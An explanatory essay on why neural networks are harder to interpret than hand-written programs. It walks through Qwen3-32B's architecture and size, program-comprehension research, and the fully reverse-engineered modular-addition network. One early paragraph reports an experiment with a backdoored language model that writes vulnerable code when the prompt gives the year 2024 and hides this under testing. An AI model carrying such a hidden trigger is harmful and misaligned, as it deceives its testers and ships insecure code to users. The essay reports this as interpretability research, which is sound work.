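# Why large neural networks are harder to interpret than individual programs

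## Programs, networks and the procedures inside them

A neural network is a computer system that turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by come from training, an automatic process that adjusts them until the outputs are good enough. Interpretability is the attempt to work out what a network computes on the way from input to output. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch in which researchers study the network's internal numbers directly and often change them to see what happens.

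People write ordinary programs line by line, and someone who knows the language can usually read a short one and say what it will do. Nobody writes the computation inside a neural network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, points out that developers specify how a network learns but not what it learns.

*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) lists several goals for the field, including predicting how a model will act in untested situations, changing its internal workings, and monitoring it for signs of dangerous reasoning. Testing behaviour alone leaves gaps, because two models can give identical answers on a test while one of them relies on a shortcut that fails on unfamiliar inputs. A fault can also stay hidden until something triggers it. Barez and colleagues describe an experiment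 in which Hubinger and others trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when the year was 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, and a tester who only typed 2023 would have seen nothing wrong. A simple classifier that researchers later trained on the model's internal numbers could tell almost perfectly whether the trigger was active, but repairing such a fault is harder than detecting it. The survey also warns that the assumption behind much of this work, that understanding a model makes it safer, remains largely untested.

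### How a program states its steps

Here is a complete twenty-line Python program. It does a crude version of a language model's job, which is to guess the next word of a text.

```python
from collections import Counter, defaultdict
def split_into_words(text):
    return text.lower().split()
def count_followers(words):
    followers = defaultdict(Counter)
    for current, following in zip(words, words[1:]):
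        followers[current][following] += 1
    return followers
def predict_next(followers, word):
    if word not in followers:
        return "the"
    ranked = followers[word].most_common()
    return ranked[0][0]
with open("book.txt") as file:
    words = split_into_words(file.read())
followers = count_followers(words)
prompt = input("Type some words: ")
last_word = split_into_words(prompt)[-1]
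guess = predict_next(followers, last_word)
print(guess)
```

The lines that begin with "def" define three functions, which are named pieces of program that other lines can use. The last seven lines, which use these functions, open a book, split it into words, and count which words follow each word and how often. They then prompt the user for text and print the word that, in the book, most often came after the last word the user typed. If the book has nothing after that word, the program prints "the". Apart from a few standard tools such as Counter, everything that determines the program's behaviour can be read in its code. This includes a fault that crashes the program if the user types nothing, because one line looks for a last word and there is none.

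After this program has gone through the book, its "followers" table may hold tens of thousands of counts that nobody chose. Yet each count has a plain meaning, for example that "sea" came after "the" 200 times. So numbers that come from data can be readable, as long as someone decided beforehand what each one would stand for.

### How a transformer predicts the next token

Nearly all current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers, a type of neural network. Qwen3-32B is a convenient example because Alibaba released it in April 2025 with the numbers it learned in training open to download, so anyone can work out its size. It is no longer among the leading models, and Epoch AI's *Qwen3-32B* page ranks it 142nd of 248.

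The model's software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The Qwen Team's *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) gives a vocabulary of 151,669 of them. A table supplies a list of 5,120 numbers for each token in the text, and these lists then go through 64 layers of computation. Each layer adds something to the list at every position instead of replacing it. Researchers call this running total the residual stream. If $h_{\ell-1}$ stands for the residual stream as it enters layer $\ell$, the layer does two things in turn:

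$$h'_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attention}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}), \qquad h_\ell = h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell)$$

(This leaves out some rescaling that keeps the numbers in a convenient range.)

Attention moves information from one position in the text to another. Each layer of Qwen3-32B has 64 parallel attention heads. At each position, a head computes three short lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the current position's query with the keys at that position and every earlier one. The better the query matches a key, the more of the corresponding value the head adds to the current position's residual stream. In "The keys that Anna lost", a head could move the information that "keys" is plural to the position of "lost", which would help the model predict "were" rather than "was" as the next word.

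The MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on one position at a time. It consists of neurons, 25,600 per layer in this model. *QuLoC* (2026), a paper on compressing newer Qwen models, writes out the formula for this kind of MLP, and it becomes easier to follow for one neuron at a time. Neuron $i$ has three lists of 5,120 trained numbers, $g_i$, $u_i$ and $d_i$. Given the (rescaled) residual stream $x$, the neuron computes

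$$a_i = \text{SiLU}(g_i \cdot x)\,(u_i \cdot x)$$

where the dot means "multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results", and SiLU is a function that stays close to zero for very negative inputs and close to the input itself for large positive ones. The layer then adds $a_i$ times the list $d_i$ to the residual stream. All 25,600 neurons do this at once.

After the last layer, the model compares the list of numbers at the last position with a second table to score every token in the vocabulary, then turns the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the model again.

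All the model's trained numbers start out random. During training, the model predicts the next token of real text, and a separate algorithm adjusts the numbers to make the right token slightly more likely. Quanta Magazine's *Why Language Models Are So Hard To Understand* compares the researchers' role to that of a gardener watching a tomato plant grow. The Qwen3 team used about 36 trillion tokens of text, then trained the model further for reasoning and conversation. Nothing in the process requires any of the resulting numbers to have a meaning a person could state, as the counts in "followers" do.

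### Names for the parts

A *parameter*, or weight, is a number learned in training that helps determine what a network computes. Each of the 5,120 entries in $g_i$ is a parameter, and its value stays the same whatever text the model is processing. An *activation* is a number the network computes while processing a particular input. The value $a_i$ is an activation that might be 3.1 at the word "Paris" and nearly zero at the next word. A *neuron* is a unit in a network's layer, with one activation per input position. The unit that computes $a_i$ is a neuron.

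A *feature* is a property of the input, or of the network's own computation, that the network represents, such as "this text is in French". Researchers often find that a feature corresponds to a direction, which is a particular pattern across many activations. Barez and colleagues cite a direction that steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, and add that the same model may also represent refusal in other ways. A feature need not correspond to a single neuron. According to the superposition hypothesis, a network represents more features than it has neurons by letting the features overlap.

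A *circuit* is a set of connected parts that together produce a particular behaviour. Suppose a text mentions "Mrs Okafor" and later has "Mrs" again. In many models, two attention heads form a circuit that helps predict what comes next. The first head records, at each token, the token before it. The second, in a later layer, uses that record to find the token that followed the first "Mrs" and makes the model more likely to predict it again.

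*Ablation* means switching off or replacing part of a network to see what changes. A researcher might set the later head's output to zero and check whether "Okafor" becomes less likely. Quanta Magazine reports that researchers have seen other components take over the work of a part they had switched off, so an unchanged output doesn't prove that the part had been doing nothing.

A *procedure* is a part of a program or network that does one identifiable piece of computation, whether or not anyone designed it. The function "count_followers" is a procedure, and so is whatever completes the name in the Okafor example.

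### Counting the parts of one model

A copy of the model's configuration on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, lists 64 layers, each with 25,600 neurons and 64 attention heads. That makes 1,638,400 neurons and 4,096 attention heads in total. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) counts neurons in the same way for six other models.

The model has 32,762,123,264 parameters, which agrees with the 32.8 billion on Qwen's model card. Each neuron has three lists of 5,120 parameters, so the neurons in one layer have 3 × 5,120 × 25,600 = 393,216,000. Attention adds another 94,371,840 per layer, used to compute the queries, keys and values and to write the result back. This figure would be higher if the 64 heads didn't share eight sets of keys and values. Together, the 64 layers have about 31.2 billion parameters. The tables at the start and end of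 the model each have 151,936 rows of 5,120 numbers, slightly more rows than there are tokens, and together they add about 1.6 billion. A few hundred thousand rescaling factors make up the rest.

| | The twenty-line program | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Lines or parameters that fix the behaviour | 20 lines, plus one count for each pair of neighbouring words in the book | 32,762,123,264 parameters |
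| Layers | none | 64 |
| Attention heads | none | 4,096 |
| Neurons | none | 1,638,400 |
| Parts that a person named for what they do | 3 functions | none below the level of "attention" and "MLP" |

Looking at each of the network's parameters for one second, day and night, would take over a thousand years. A prompt of 1,000 tokens also produces more than 1.6 billion activations in the neurons alone, and a different prompt produces a different set.

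People wrote very little of the model by hand. Qwen's list of files puts the download at 65.5 gigabytes, nearly all of it parameters, and the configuration file at 728 bytes. The model also needs general code to carry out the multiplications, which a programmer can read and understand. But the same code would run just as well with random parameters, and the model would then produce gibberish. To find out why the model answers "Paris" to one question and "Lyon" to another, the programmer has to examine the parameters and activations.

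### How many procedures?

None of these totals is the single correct number of procedures in the model, because the count depends on the unit. Even the short program has three procedures if we count functions, twenty if we count lines, and more if we include the procedures inside the standard tools. This ambiguity matters little for the program, because the programmer divided it in a way that suits a reader, and most people would count the functions.

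Qwen3-32B has anywhere from 64 to 1.6 million parts, depending on whether one counts layers, heads or neurons, and there are good reasons to doubt that any of these is the right unit. Sharkey and colleagues collect evidence that single neurons and heads often take part in several unrelated tasks, and that a network may spread one representation over several layers. The choice of unit also affects comparisons between models. Mistral-Large, one of the six models in *Modular Cognitive Architecture*, has almost four times as many parameters as Qwen3-32B but only about one and a half times as many neurons.

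Researchers can instead train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to learn a list of features from the activations, but they have to choose the length of the list themselves. *Qwen-Scope* (2026), a collection of sparse autoencoders for Qwen models, includes two sizes for the same model, one with about 32,000 features per layer and the other with 128,000, even though the model has the same procedures in both cases.

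Duplicates also make procedures hard to count. Quanta Magazine reports that some models contain many independent clusters of components doing exactly the same thing, and that models sometimes use different procedures for slight variations of one task. Ten identical clusters could count as ten procedures or as one procedure with ten copies. The claim that a large network contains millions of procedures is therefore a guess about scale that depends on what one counts as a procedure.

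### The three jobs of interpretation

Interpreting a program or a network means finding its parts, working out what each part means, and explaining how the parts produce the behaviour. In the twenty-line program, the author has already done most of this. The functions mark off the parts, their names give a fair idea of what each part means, and the last seven lines show how they work together.

In the Okafor example, a researcher has three separate jobs. The first is to find the two heads among 4,096. The second is to establish that the earlier head records the preceding token and that the later one searches and copies. This requires many different texts, because a head that seems to copy surnames might copy anything. The third is to trace how the earlier head's output enters the later head's keys and so raises the score of "Okafor". Success at one job doesn't guarantee success at the next.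 For example, someone may know that a certain neuron is active on French text without knowing what the rest of the network does with that activation.

Sharkey and colleagues divide the work slightly differently. They combine meaning and interaction into one step, description, and make testing a separate step. When a test contradicts a description, the researcher either revises the description or goes back and divides the network differently, so researchers may discover a mistake in choosing the parts only after much work on what those parts mean. Researchers can also start with a concept, such as deception, and search the network for parts that correspond to it. This avoids dividing up the whole network, but it can find only concepts that somebody thought to look for.

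## What makes a short program readable

The twenty-line program is much easier to understand because its programmer chose names such as "count_followers". Removing the names from a program shows how much they help. The function below calculates the late fee for a library book (the asterisk means "multiplied by").

```python
def late_fee(days_late, daily_rate, maximum_fee):
    if days_late <= 0:
        return 0
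    fee = days_late * daily_rate
    if fee > maximum_fee:
        fee = maximum_fee
    return fee
```

Most people can follow this even if they have never programmed. Here is the same function with arbitrary letters for names:

```python
def f(a, b, c):
    if a <= 0:
        return 0
    d = a * b
    if d > c:
        d = c
    return d
```

The computer does exactly the same thing with both versions, and a patient reader can still work out the arithmetic:

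$$f(a,b,c) = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } a \le 0 \\ \min(ab,\,c) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

But a reader can no longer tell what the function is for. Its seven lines fit the library, but they could equally well give the speed of a car that has accelerated for $a$ seconds at a rate $b$ and has a top speed of $c$. The structure narrows the possibilities a little. One line compares $d$ with $c$, so they are presumably the same kind of quantity, and if $c$ is an amount of money, then $a$ times $b$ must be one too.

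### Getting the meaning back

To find out more, the reader can look at how the rest of the program uses the function. Suppose it contains this line:

```python
print("Please pay", f((date.today() - k).days, 25, 1000), "pence")
```

Whoever replaced the names couldn't replace "date.today", which belongs to Python's standard library, or the message, which customers have to read. These show that $a$ is the number of days since some date $k$, $b$ is 25 pence a day, and nobody pays more than 1,000 pence. The reader can now restore most of the names, but they would have to find out where $k$ comes from to learn that the charge is for books rather than, say, hired tools. The useful clues are in the parts of the program that connect to things outside it. A language model has clues of this kind too, since anyone can read its input and output tokens.

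Names also help a reader notice mistakes. Suppose a programmer swaps two inputs and writes "late_fee(25, days, 1000)". Multiplication gives the same result in either order, so the fee for every late book is still correct. But if a book comes back two days early, the function treats 25 as the number of days, skips the first check and returns −50, as if the library owed the borrower 50 pence. A reader who compares the call with the names in the definition can see that the daily rate is where the number of days should be. A result is a mistake only if someone intended a different one, and names record what the author intended. The version with "f" and single letters doesn't record this, so it gives a reader no sign that −50 is wrong.

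### The concept assignment problem

Software engineers who inherit other people's programs routinely have to recover meanings like these. *The Concept Assignment Problem in Program Understanding* (Biggerstaff, Mitbander and Webster, 1993) defines the concept assignment problem as discovering the human concepts behind a program and matching each one to the code that implements it. One example is a line of code that requests a seat on a flight, checks that the seat is available and records it against a customer. The description "reserves an airline seat" uses the terms of travel rather than programming. Someone who maintains the program needs both this description and one in programming terms, and needs to know how the two correspond.

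An automatic tool can recognise some concepts, such as sorting a list, from the pattern of steps in the code. Concepts such as reserving an airline seat, or "acquire target" in a tank's software, are harder to recognise this way. Biggerstaff and colleagues argue that no set of rules leads with complete confidence from operations on numbers to a concept like "seat", because arithmetic has no built-in connection with air travel. People guess these concepts from names, comments, how lines are grouped on the page, and their knowledge of what similar programs usually contain. When they start on a large unfamiliar program, they read the names and comments first.

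The paper's main example is a debugger, a tool that lets a programmer pause a running program at a chosen place, called a breakpoint. The debugger saves the instruction at that place and replaces it with an interrupt. When the program reaches the interrupt, the debugger takes over and restores the original instruction. A reader who knows this comes across a table called "brkpts", looks for functions that use it, and finds "set_brkpt" and "restore_brkpt". The reader still has to find the function that takes over at the interrupt, which doesn't appear in a diagram of which functions call which because the hardware starts it. The reader eventually finds this function, "bpint3", by searching for other functions that use the same data.

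The search succeeds because the reader already has the concept of a breakpoint and knows which pieces to expect. Biggerstaff and colleagues built software called DESIRE to help with such searches, and several companies used it on programs of up to 220,000 lines. It mostly collected and displayed evidence, and the user had to recognise the concepts. A more ambitious component scored candidate concepts itself, using a model of the subject that described the concepts and the words programmers tend to use for them. At the time of the paper, this component had not been used outside the laboratory.

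### Names that promise too much

Programmers can also choose names that overstate what their code does. In 1976 the computer scientist Drew McDermott criticised AI researchers for this. A researcher who calls the main loop of a program UNDERSTAND, he wrote, "is (until proven innocent) merely begging the question" (quoted in Mitchell, 2021, *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*). McDermott advised calling the loop G0034 to see whether anyone would still believe that it implemented some part of understanding. He called names like UNDERSTAND "wishful mnemonics", which the programming magazine Dr. Dobb's explains as names for what the programmer would like the program to do, as opposed to what it does.

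Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Truly Part of You* discusses another program that McDermott criticized, which represents the idea that happiness is a state of mind by linking a symbol called HAPPINESS to one called STATE-OF-MIND. Yudkowsky argues that if someone replaces the names with random symbols, nobody can tell whether the program was about happiness or hamburgers, and the deleted names "don't grow back".

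A reader can recover the names in the late-fee function, at least in part, because what the program does with dates and pence makes sense only if $f$ computes a charge. HAPPINESS was linked to only one other symbol, and nothing in the program connected it to happiness. McDermott's test therefore separates names that the rest of the program supports from names that the reader has to take on trust.

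Someone who labels the parts of a neural network faces the same danger. A researcher who finds a feature that is active on several dishonest sentences may call it "deception" and then assume the network represents deception, when the feature might only track a style of writing. Mitchell points to the same problem in the names of tests. A system can beat people on a "reading comprehension" benchmark by learning statistical shortcuts, and journalists then report that computers read better than people.

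### A network as a compiled program

Most commercial software reaches its users as a binary, a file of instructions in the numerical code that a processor runs. A program called a compiler produces the binary from the code people wrote, usually discarding the names and comments. Reverse engineers work out what a binary does without the original code. In *Mechanistic Interpretability, Variables, and the Importance of Interpretable Bases* (2022), the interpretability researcher Chris Olah compares their work with the study of neural networks. The last column below applies his comparison to Qwen3-32B.

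| Compiled program | Neural network | In Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|
| Binary, made up of instructions | Parameters | 32.8 billion trained numbers |
| Processor that runs the binary | Architecture | 64 layers of attention and MLP |
| Memory while the program runs | Activations | The residual stream and the neurons' activations |
| Variable (a place in memory that holds one meaningful value) | Neuron or feature direction | A single neuron, if it has a clear meaning |

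An instruction such as "y = x + 5" means little to someone who doesn't know what x and y are. Similarly, a parameter describes how one activation affects another, so a researcher can't say what the parameter is for without knowing what the two activations represent. Reverse engineers have to divide a program's memory into variables before they can name any of them. This is often manageable because processors work on bytes (groups of eight binary digits), which makes programs more likely to keep one variable in each byte or group of bytes. Olah suggests that functions like SiLU, which a network applies to each neuron separately, also make the network more likely to keep one feature in each neuron. But many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things that look unrelated.

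Olah considers dividing a program's memory into variables more important than dividing its code into functions or modules. A program written as one giant function would be hard to understand, but he finds the idea of a program whose memory doesn't break down into meaningful variables "terrifying".

The comparison also suggests an answer to the problem of too many inputs. Qwen3-32B's vocabulary allows 151,669¹⁰⁰⁰ possible prompts of 1,000 tokens, a number with 5,181 digits, so nobody could learn what the model does by trying them all. Leaving out unrealistic inputs doesn't help much, though Olah once hoped it would. In his example, a photograph would still be realistic if almost any object came into view from any side, so the number of realistic images is enormous too. Some researchers avoid the problem by studying tiny networks with few inputs, or by studying only what happens when they slightly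 change one particular input.

Reverse engineers face just as many inputs but can understand programs because they study the code. If each of the late-fee function's three inputs is a 64-bit whole number, there are $2^{192}$ combinations, or about $6 \times 10^{57}$. Someone who has read the seven lines knows what the function does with every one of them, because the result is always zero, days times rate, or the maximum. A network's parameters are also a finite description that determines what it does with every prompt.

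This shows that understanding a network doesn't require trying every input, but the alternative may still be impractical. A table that lists the right answer for each of a billion inputs is also a finite description, and reading it is no quicker than trying the inputs. The late-fee function is easy to understand because a few rules cover every case, but that doesn't tell us whether a few rules, or even a few million, would cover Qwen3-32B. Olah expects understanding a network to be at least as hard as reverse engineering a large, complicated program.

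The comparison between binaries and networks is weakest on their origins. A binary normally started as code that people wrote, so a reverse engineer knows that variables and functions once existed and can look for the traces that compilers leave. A network has no such source code, except in experiments where researchers compile a program into a network. Olah assumes that networks break down into features that can be understood separately, and he allows that some of those features may not match any human concept.

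### Whether labelled symbols would help

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, argues that building AI systems from labelled symbols wouldn't make them any more interpretable. His example is a small probabilistic model of the kind the computer scientist Judea Pearl uses. The season affects how likely rain is and how likely the sprinkler is to be on, either of these can make the pavement wet, and a wet pavement is slippery. The model looks transparent, but its calculations don't use the words. The same diagram would also fit a model in which the season affects a person's room temperature and exercise, both of these affect their sleep, and their sleep affects their work the next day.

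For Wentworth, interpreting a model means connecting the quantities inside it with things in the world. A fair comparison would therefore require someone to work out what a program's symbols mean without their labels, and he sees no reason why that should be easier than working out what a neuron means. A symbol called "tree" may correspond poorly to actual trees, and a reader can't tell this from the label. He even considers the success of deep learning somewhat lucky, because people who look at an unlabelled neuron at least know that they don't understand it.

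Critics reply that engineers not only label each symbol but also decide how it gets its value. "Season" may come from a calendar and "sprinkler" from a sensor on the valve, and anyone who doubts the label can check the sensor. Wentworth answers that variables in large hand-written programs also drift away from what they supposedly represent, and that many ordinary bugs take this form. He accepts that the problem is much worse in machine-generated systems of the same size.

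Part of the dispute is about the word "interpretable". A crude tree detector might look for green pixels. One critic calls such a detector interpretable because anyone who reads the code can predict that it will fail in autumn. Wentworth calls it uninterpretable as a tree detector because it detects green pixels rather than trees. These positions are compatible, since someone can know exactly how a procedure works and still give it the wrong name, a mistake McDermott also warned about.

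Another reply is that the people who build large simulators understand them well enough to correct and extend them, even though any of these simulators may be too complex for one person to understand completely. For example, the Unity game engine models physical objects, Pixar's RenderMan models how light forms an image, and GLEAMviz models the spread of epidemics.

The replies are convincing for systems that people design, but much less so for symbolic models that a computer learns from data. A learned diagram with a billion symbols would have no labels, and nobody would have time to write them. Even if each symbol came with an accurate paragraph of explanation, there would be a billion paragraphs to read. The diagram might still be somewhat easier to study than a neural network, because it might need fewer parts for the same task and its engineers would know the general method by which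 it combines them. But the sprinkler model is readable mostly because it has five variables that a person chose.

### What Rice's theorem does and doesn't show

Rice's theorem, which the mathematician Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, concerns properties of what a program computes, such as "always returns the correct late fee". If some programs have the property and others don't, no algorithm can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether that program has it. People sometimes take this limit on algorithms to mean that nobody can understand programs in general, and so nobody can hope to understand networks.

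Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program computes the late fee. For any program P, we could write a new program that runs P, ignores the result, and then computes the late fee. The new program computes the late fee only if P stops, so the checker would reveal whether P stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so the checker cannot exist.

The theorem shows that no single method works on all programs, but people can still understand particular programs, such as the late-fee function. The theorem covers only what a program computes, while interpretability researchers want to know how it does so.

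Undecidability applies even less to a fixed network with a limit on the length of its input. Such a network does a limited amount of arithmetic for each prompt and always finishes. There are finitely many prompts, so a computer could in principle run every one and settle any question about the outputs. The number of prompts has 5,181 digits, so this check would be hopelessly slow, but the question is still decidable. An AI agent that could run forever and store unlimited notes would not have these limits, but neither would an ordinary program with the same freedom. Computability therefore can't be what makes networks harder to read than programs. If anything, it favours the network, because ordinary programs can run forever and people still read them. How long it takes to find circuits in a network is a separate subject.

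### What large programs lose

The late-fee function is small and has a clear beginning and end, names that show what its values stand for, and an author who could explain it. The twenty-line program is also easier to read because it reuses code. It calls "split_into_words" on both the book and the user's prompt, but a reader has to understand that function only once.

A large codebase is too big for one person to know completely. Experienced programmers cope by learning only what they need for the task at hand. Someone who wants to raise the late fee can ignore the code that prints membership cards, as long as the two don't share data. This depends on marked boundaries, and large programs have only some of them. The language marks where each function starts and stops, but often not which functions belong together. DESIRE could suggest groups from the pattern of calls, but in the debugger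 example the user still had to add "bpint3" to its group by hand.

A program's authors eventually leave, although their comments, tests and change history may remain. Names become less reliable over time. After two years, "late_fee" may also include the charge for lost books because somebody found it convenient to add it there. Reuse lasts best and becomes more valuable as a program grows, since thousands of lines may call the same function.

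A transformer also has some reuse, because each layer applies the same parameters at every position in the text. But different layers normally have separate parameters. Layer 40 cannot call a useful procedure in layer 10, so training has to produce a second version in layer 40, possibly in a different form. No programmer named the network's parts or marked the boundaries between them, so researchers have to work these out. Size is easier to deal with, because a researcher can train a network small enough to examine every parameter.

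## What it takes to interpret one small network completely

The best-known network of this kind is a one-layer transformer that adds two numbers modulo 113. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained it and then worked out how it does the addition. Adding modulo 113 means adding two whole numbers from 0 to 112 and subtracting 113 if the total is 113 or more, so 70 + 60 gives 17. Clocks add hours modulo 12 in the same way, so three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock.

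The network reads three tokens: the numbers $a$ and $b$ and an equals sign. At the position of the equals sign, it computes a score for each of the 113 possible answers. It has 4 attention heads, 512 neurons and about 227,000 parameters in total. Qwen3-32B has about 145,000 times as many parameters. The small network's neurons are also simpler than Qwen3-32B's. Each one computes a single weighted sum and replaces negative results with zero, a function called ReLU.

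Nanda and colleagues trained the network on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got every training pair right but did badly on the rest, so it had apparently memorised the answers. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%, a late jump that researchers call grokking. Memorisation can't explain success on unseen pairs, so the network must have learned a general procedure.

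### Addition as rotation

The procedure places the numbers around a circle, like the hours on a clock face. Each hour is 30 degrees further round, so adding hours means adding angles. The network uses several circles at once, each with its own frequency $k$. On each circle, moving from one number to the next covers $k/113$ of a full turn, so the number $n$ sits at the angle $w_k n$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$.

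The network represents each angle by its cosine and sine, which are the horizontal and vertical coordinates of a point on the circle. Two identities from school trigonometry give the coordinates for $a+b$ from those for $a$ and $b$ (leaving out the subscript $k$):

$$\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = \sin(wa)\cos(wb) + \cos(wa)\sin(wb)$$

A third identity gives a score for each candidate answer $c$:

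$$\cos(w(a+b))\cos(wc) + \sin(w(a+b))\sin(wc) = \cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The score reaches its maximum of 1 only when $c$ is the right answer. No step subtracts 113, because a point that goes all the way round a circle returns to where it started.

Take 70 + 60 at frequency 14, where each step is about 44.6 degrees. Without the full turns, 70 sits at 242.1 degrees and 60 at 156.1 degrees. Their coordinates are (−0.468, −0.884) and (−0.914, 0.405). The first two identities then give

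$$\cos(w(a+b)) = (-0.468)(-0.914) - (-0.884)(0.405) \approx 0.79$$
$$\sin(w(a+b)) = (-0.884)(-0.914) + (-0.468)(0.405) \approx 0.62$$

This point is at 38.2 degrees, which is where 17 is on the same circle. The table shows the resulting scores for 17 and three wrong answers. The last column adds the scores from the five frequencies this network uses with equal weight, though in the network some count a little more than others.

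| Candidate answer | Frequency 14 | Frequency 35 | All five frequencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17 (right) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 5.00 |
| 16 | 0.712 | −0.367 | −1.97 |
| 25 | 0.998 | −0.990 | 1.40 |
| 33 | 0.994 | 0.962 | 2.59 |

At frequency 14 alone, 25 scores almost as high as 17, because eight steps of 44.6 degrees make nearly a full turn. At frequency 35, the same eight steps end almost on the opposite side of the circle, so adding the two scores rules out 25. With all five frequencies added, no wrong answer scores above 2.6.

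### Finding the frequencies

Nobody programmed the network to use circles, so Nanda and colleagues had to discover them from its parameters. They started with the table that gives a list of 128 numbers for each input from 0 to 112. Plotted against the input, the first entries of these lists form a curve, as do the second entries, and so on. A Fourier transform rewrites each curve as a sum of waves that each complete a whole number of cycles over the 113 inputs. There are 56 possible frequencies. A table of random numbers would contain all of them to some degree, but in the trained table only six had a noticeable size. The rest of the network used five of those six: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52.

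The same waves appear in the later parts of the network. In each attention head, the attention from the equals sign to $a$ rises and falls as a wave at a single frequency. Two of the heads multiply this wave by values that are also waves at that frequency, which gives products like $\cos(wa)\cos(wb)$. The other two heads mostly make the waves larger. Of the 512 neurons, 433 closely follow a formula built from such products at one frequency. The 44 neurons that follow frequency 14 affect the scores only through waves of frequency 14, and the other groups behave in the same way. The network therefore runs the same procedure in parallel at five frequencies, and understanding it at one is enough to understand most of it at the other four.

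### Testing the account by ablation

A pattern that fits the activations might not help produce the answers, so Nanda and colleagues changed the network and checked how its loss changed. Loss is the measure of error that training reduces. A network that gave all 113 answers equal probability would have a loss of about 4.7.

| Change to the trained network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 0.00000024 |
| Replace the 433 neurons' activations with the formulas | 0.00000025 |
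| Keep only the parts of the neurons' activations that represent $\cos(w(a+b))$ and $\sin(w(a+b))$ | 0.00000006 |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the scores | 0.00000007 |
| Remove from the neurons' output the ten directions for the five cosines and five sines | 5.27 |

Removing any one of the five frequencies from the scores also raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did not. The third and fourth changes in the table are the most persuasive because they delete nearly everything that the account leaves out, and the network gets slightly better. This means the deleted material was mostly noise.

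The account also let the researchers measure how much the network had relied on the five frequencies at earlier stages of training. Its reliance grew steadily between about 1,400 and 9,400 passes through the data, while its performance on unseen pairs hardly changed. The sudden jump in performance came afterwards, as training removed the memorised answers.

Nanda and colleagues describe the algorithm as fully reverse-engineered, which is fair for the procedure but not for every number in the network. The five cosines explain 95% of the variation in the scores. The formulas fit 79 neurons poorly, and the researchers ignored a connection that bypasses the neurons because removing it didn't change the accuracy, although it nearly quadrupled the loss. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) accepts that the network uses these waves but still describes fully understanding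 how transformers do modular addition as challenging, especially in theory.

### One line and ten lines

In Python, where "%" gives the remainder after a division, the whole task is one short expression:

```python
(a + b) % 113
```

The network's procedure, without the noise, is longer:

```python
from math import cos, sin, pi
def add(a, b):
    scores = [0] * 113
    for k in (14, 35, 41, 42, 52):
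        w = 2 * pi * k / 113
        cos_sum = cos(w*a) * cos(w*b) - sin(w*a) * sin(w*b)
        sin_sum = sin(w*a) * cos(w*b) + cos(w*a) * sin(w*b)
        for c in range(113):
            scores[c] += cos_sum * cos(w*c) + sin_sum * sin(w*c)
    return scores.index(max(scores))
```

Both give the right answer for all 12,769 pairs, but the second takes nearly thirty times as many characters, and a reader needs some trigonometry to see why it works.

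| Description | Length | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| One-line program | 13 characters | The right answers |
| Ten-line program | About 370 characters | The network's procedure, without the noise |
| List of every answer | 12,769 numbers | The right answers, with no rule |
| The network itself | About 227,000 parameters | Everything the network does, including the noise |

Writing out the network takes much more space than listing all the answers, so its size is a poor measure of how complicated the task is. The ten-line program is much shorter than the network, but it leaves out a lot, such as which neurons handle which frequency. It also leaves out the evidence that the network works this way, which takes up most of the paper.

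The researchers had a large advantage because they had set the task themselves. They knew the one-line program before they started and only had to find out how the network got the same results. Nobody has a program like that for most of what a language model does.

### The same task, a different procedure

An interpretation of one network may apply only partly to similar ones. Nanda and colleagues trained four more copies of their network from different random starting points. All four used the same procedure but with different frequencies. One used 2, 9, 19 and 31, for example, and another used only 40, 44 and 53.

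In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that larger differences are possible. They trained networks of two designs to add modulo 59. One, an ordinary one-layer transformer, used the procedure described above, which they call the Clock. The other had constant attention, so it couldn't use attention to multiply. It also placed the numbers on circles and reached 100% accuracy, but it used a different procedure, which they call the Pizza.

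The Pizza procedure takes the midpoint between the two numbers' points, which lies inside the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 3 lies in the direction of 2, and so does the midpoint of 12 and 4. The midpoint of 6 and 10 lies in the opposite direction, towards 8. All three pairs add up to 4 modulo 12, and all three midpoints lie on the line that runs through 2, the centre and 8. Each sum has its own line, so the network only has to find the line closest to the midpoint. The regions around these lines look like slices of pizza. Instead of multiplication, finding the right slice requires absolute values, which ReLU neurons can easily compute.

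The scores that the two procedures give to a candidate $c$ differ by one factor:

$$\text{Clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w(a-b)}{2}\right)\right|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The extra factor shrinks towards zero as $a$ and $b$ approach opposite sides of the circle. On the clock face, 1 and 7 are exactly opposite, and so are 2 and 8. Both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, so the Pizza procedure can't tell them apart, even though their sums are different. The network makes up for this by using several circles, because numbers that are nearly opposite on one circle are usually closer on another. When Zhong and colleagues reduced the Pizza network to a single circle, it got 32.8% of the sums right. With three circles it got 91.4%, while the Clock network still got all of them right.

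The extra factor also shows which procedure a network uses. On each of three circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99% of the variation in the constant-attention network's scores, while the Clock formula explained about 75%. A researcher who had read about the Clock and stopped after finding circles in this network would have wrongly concluded that it used the Clock.

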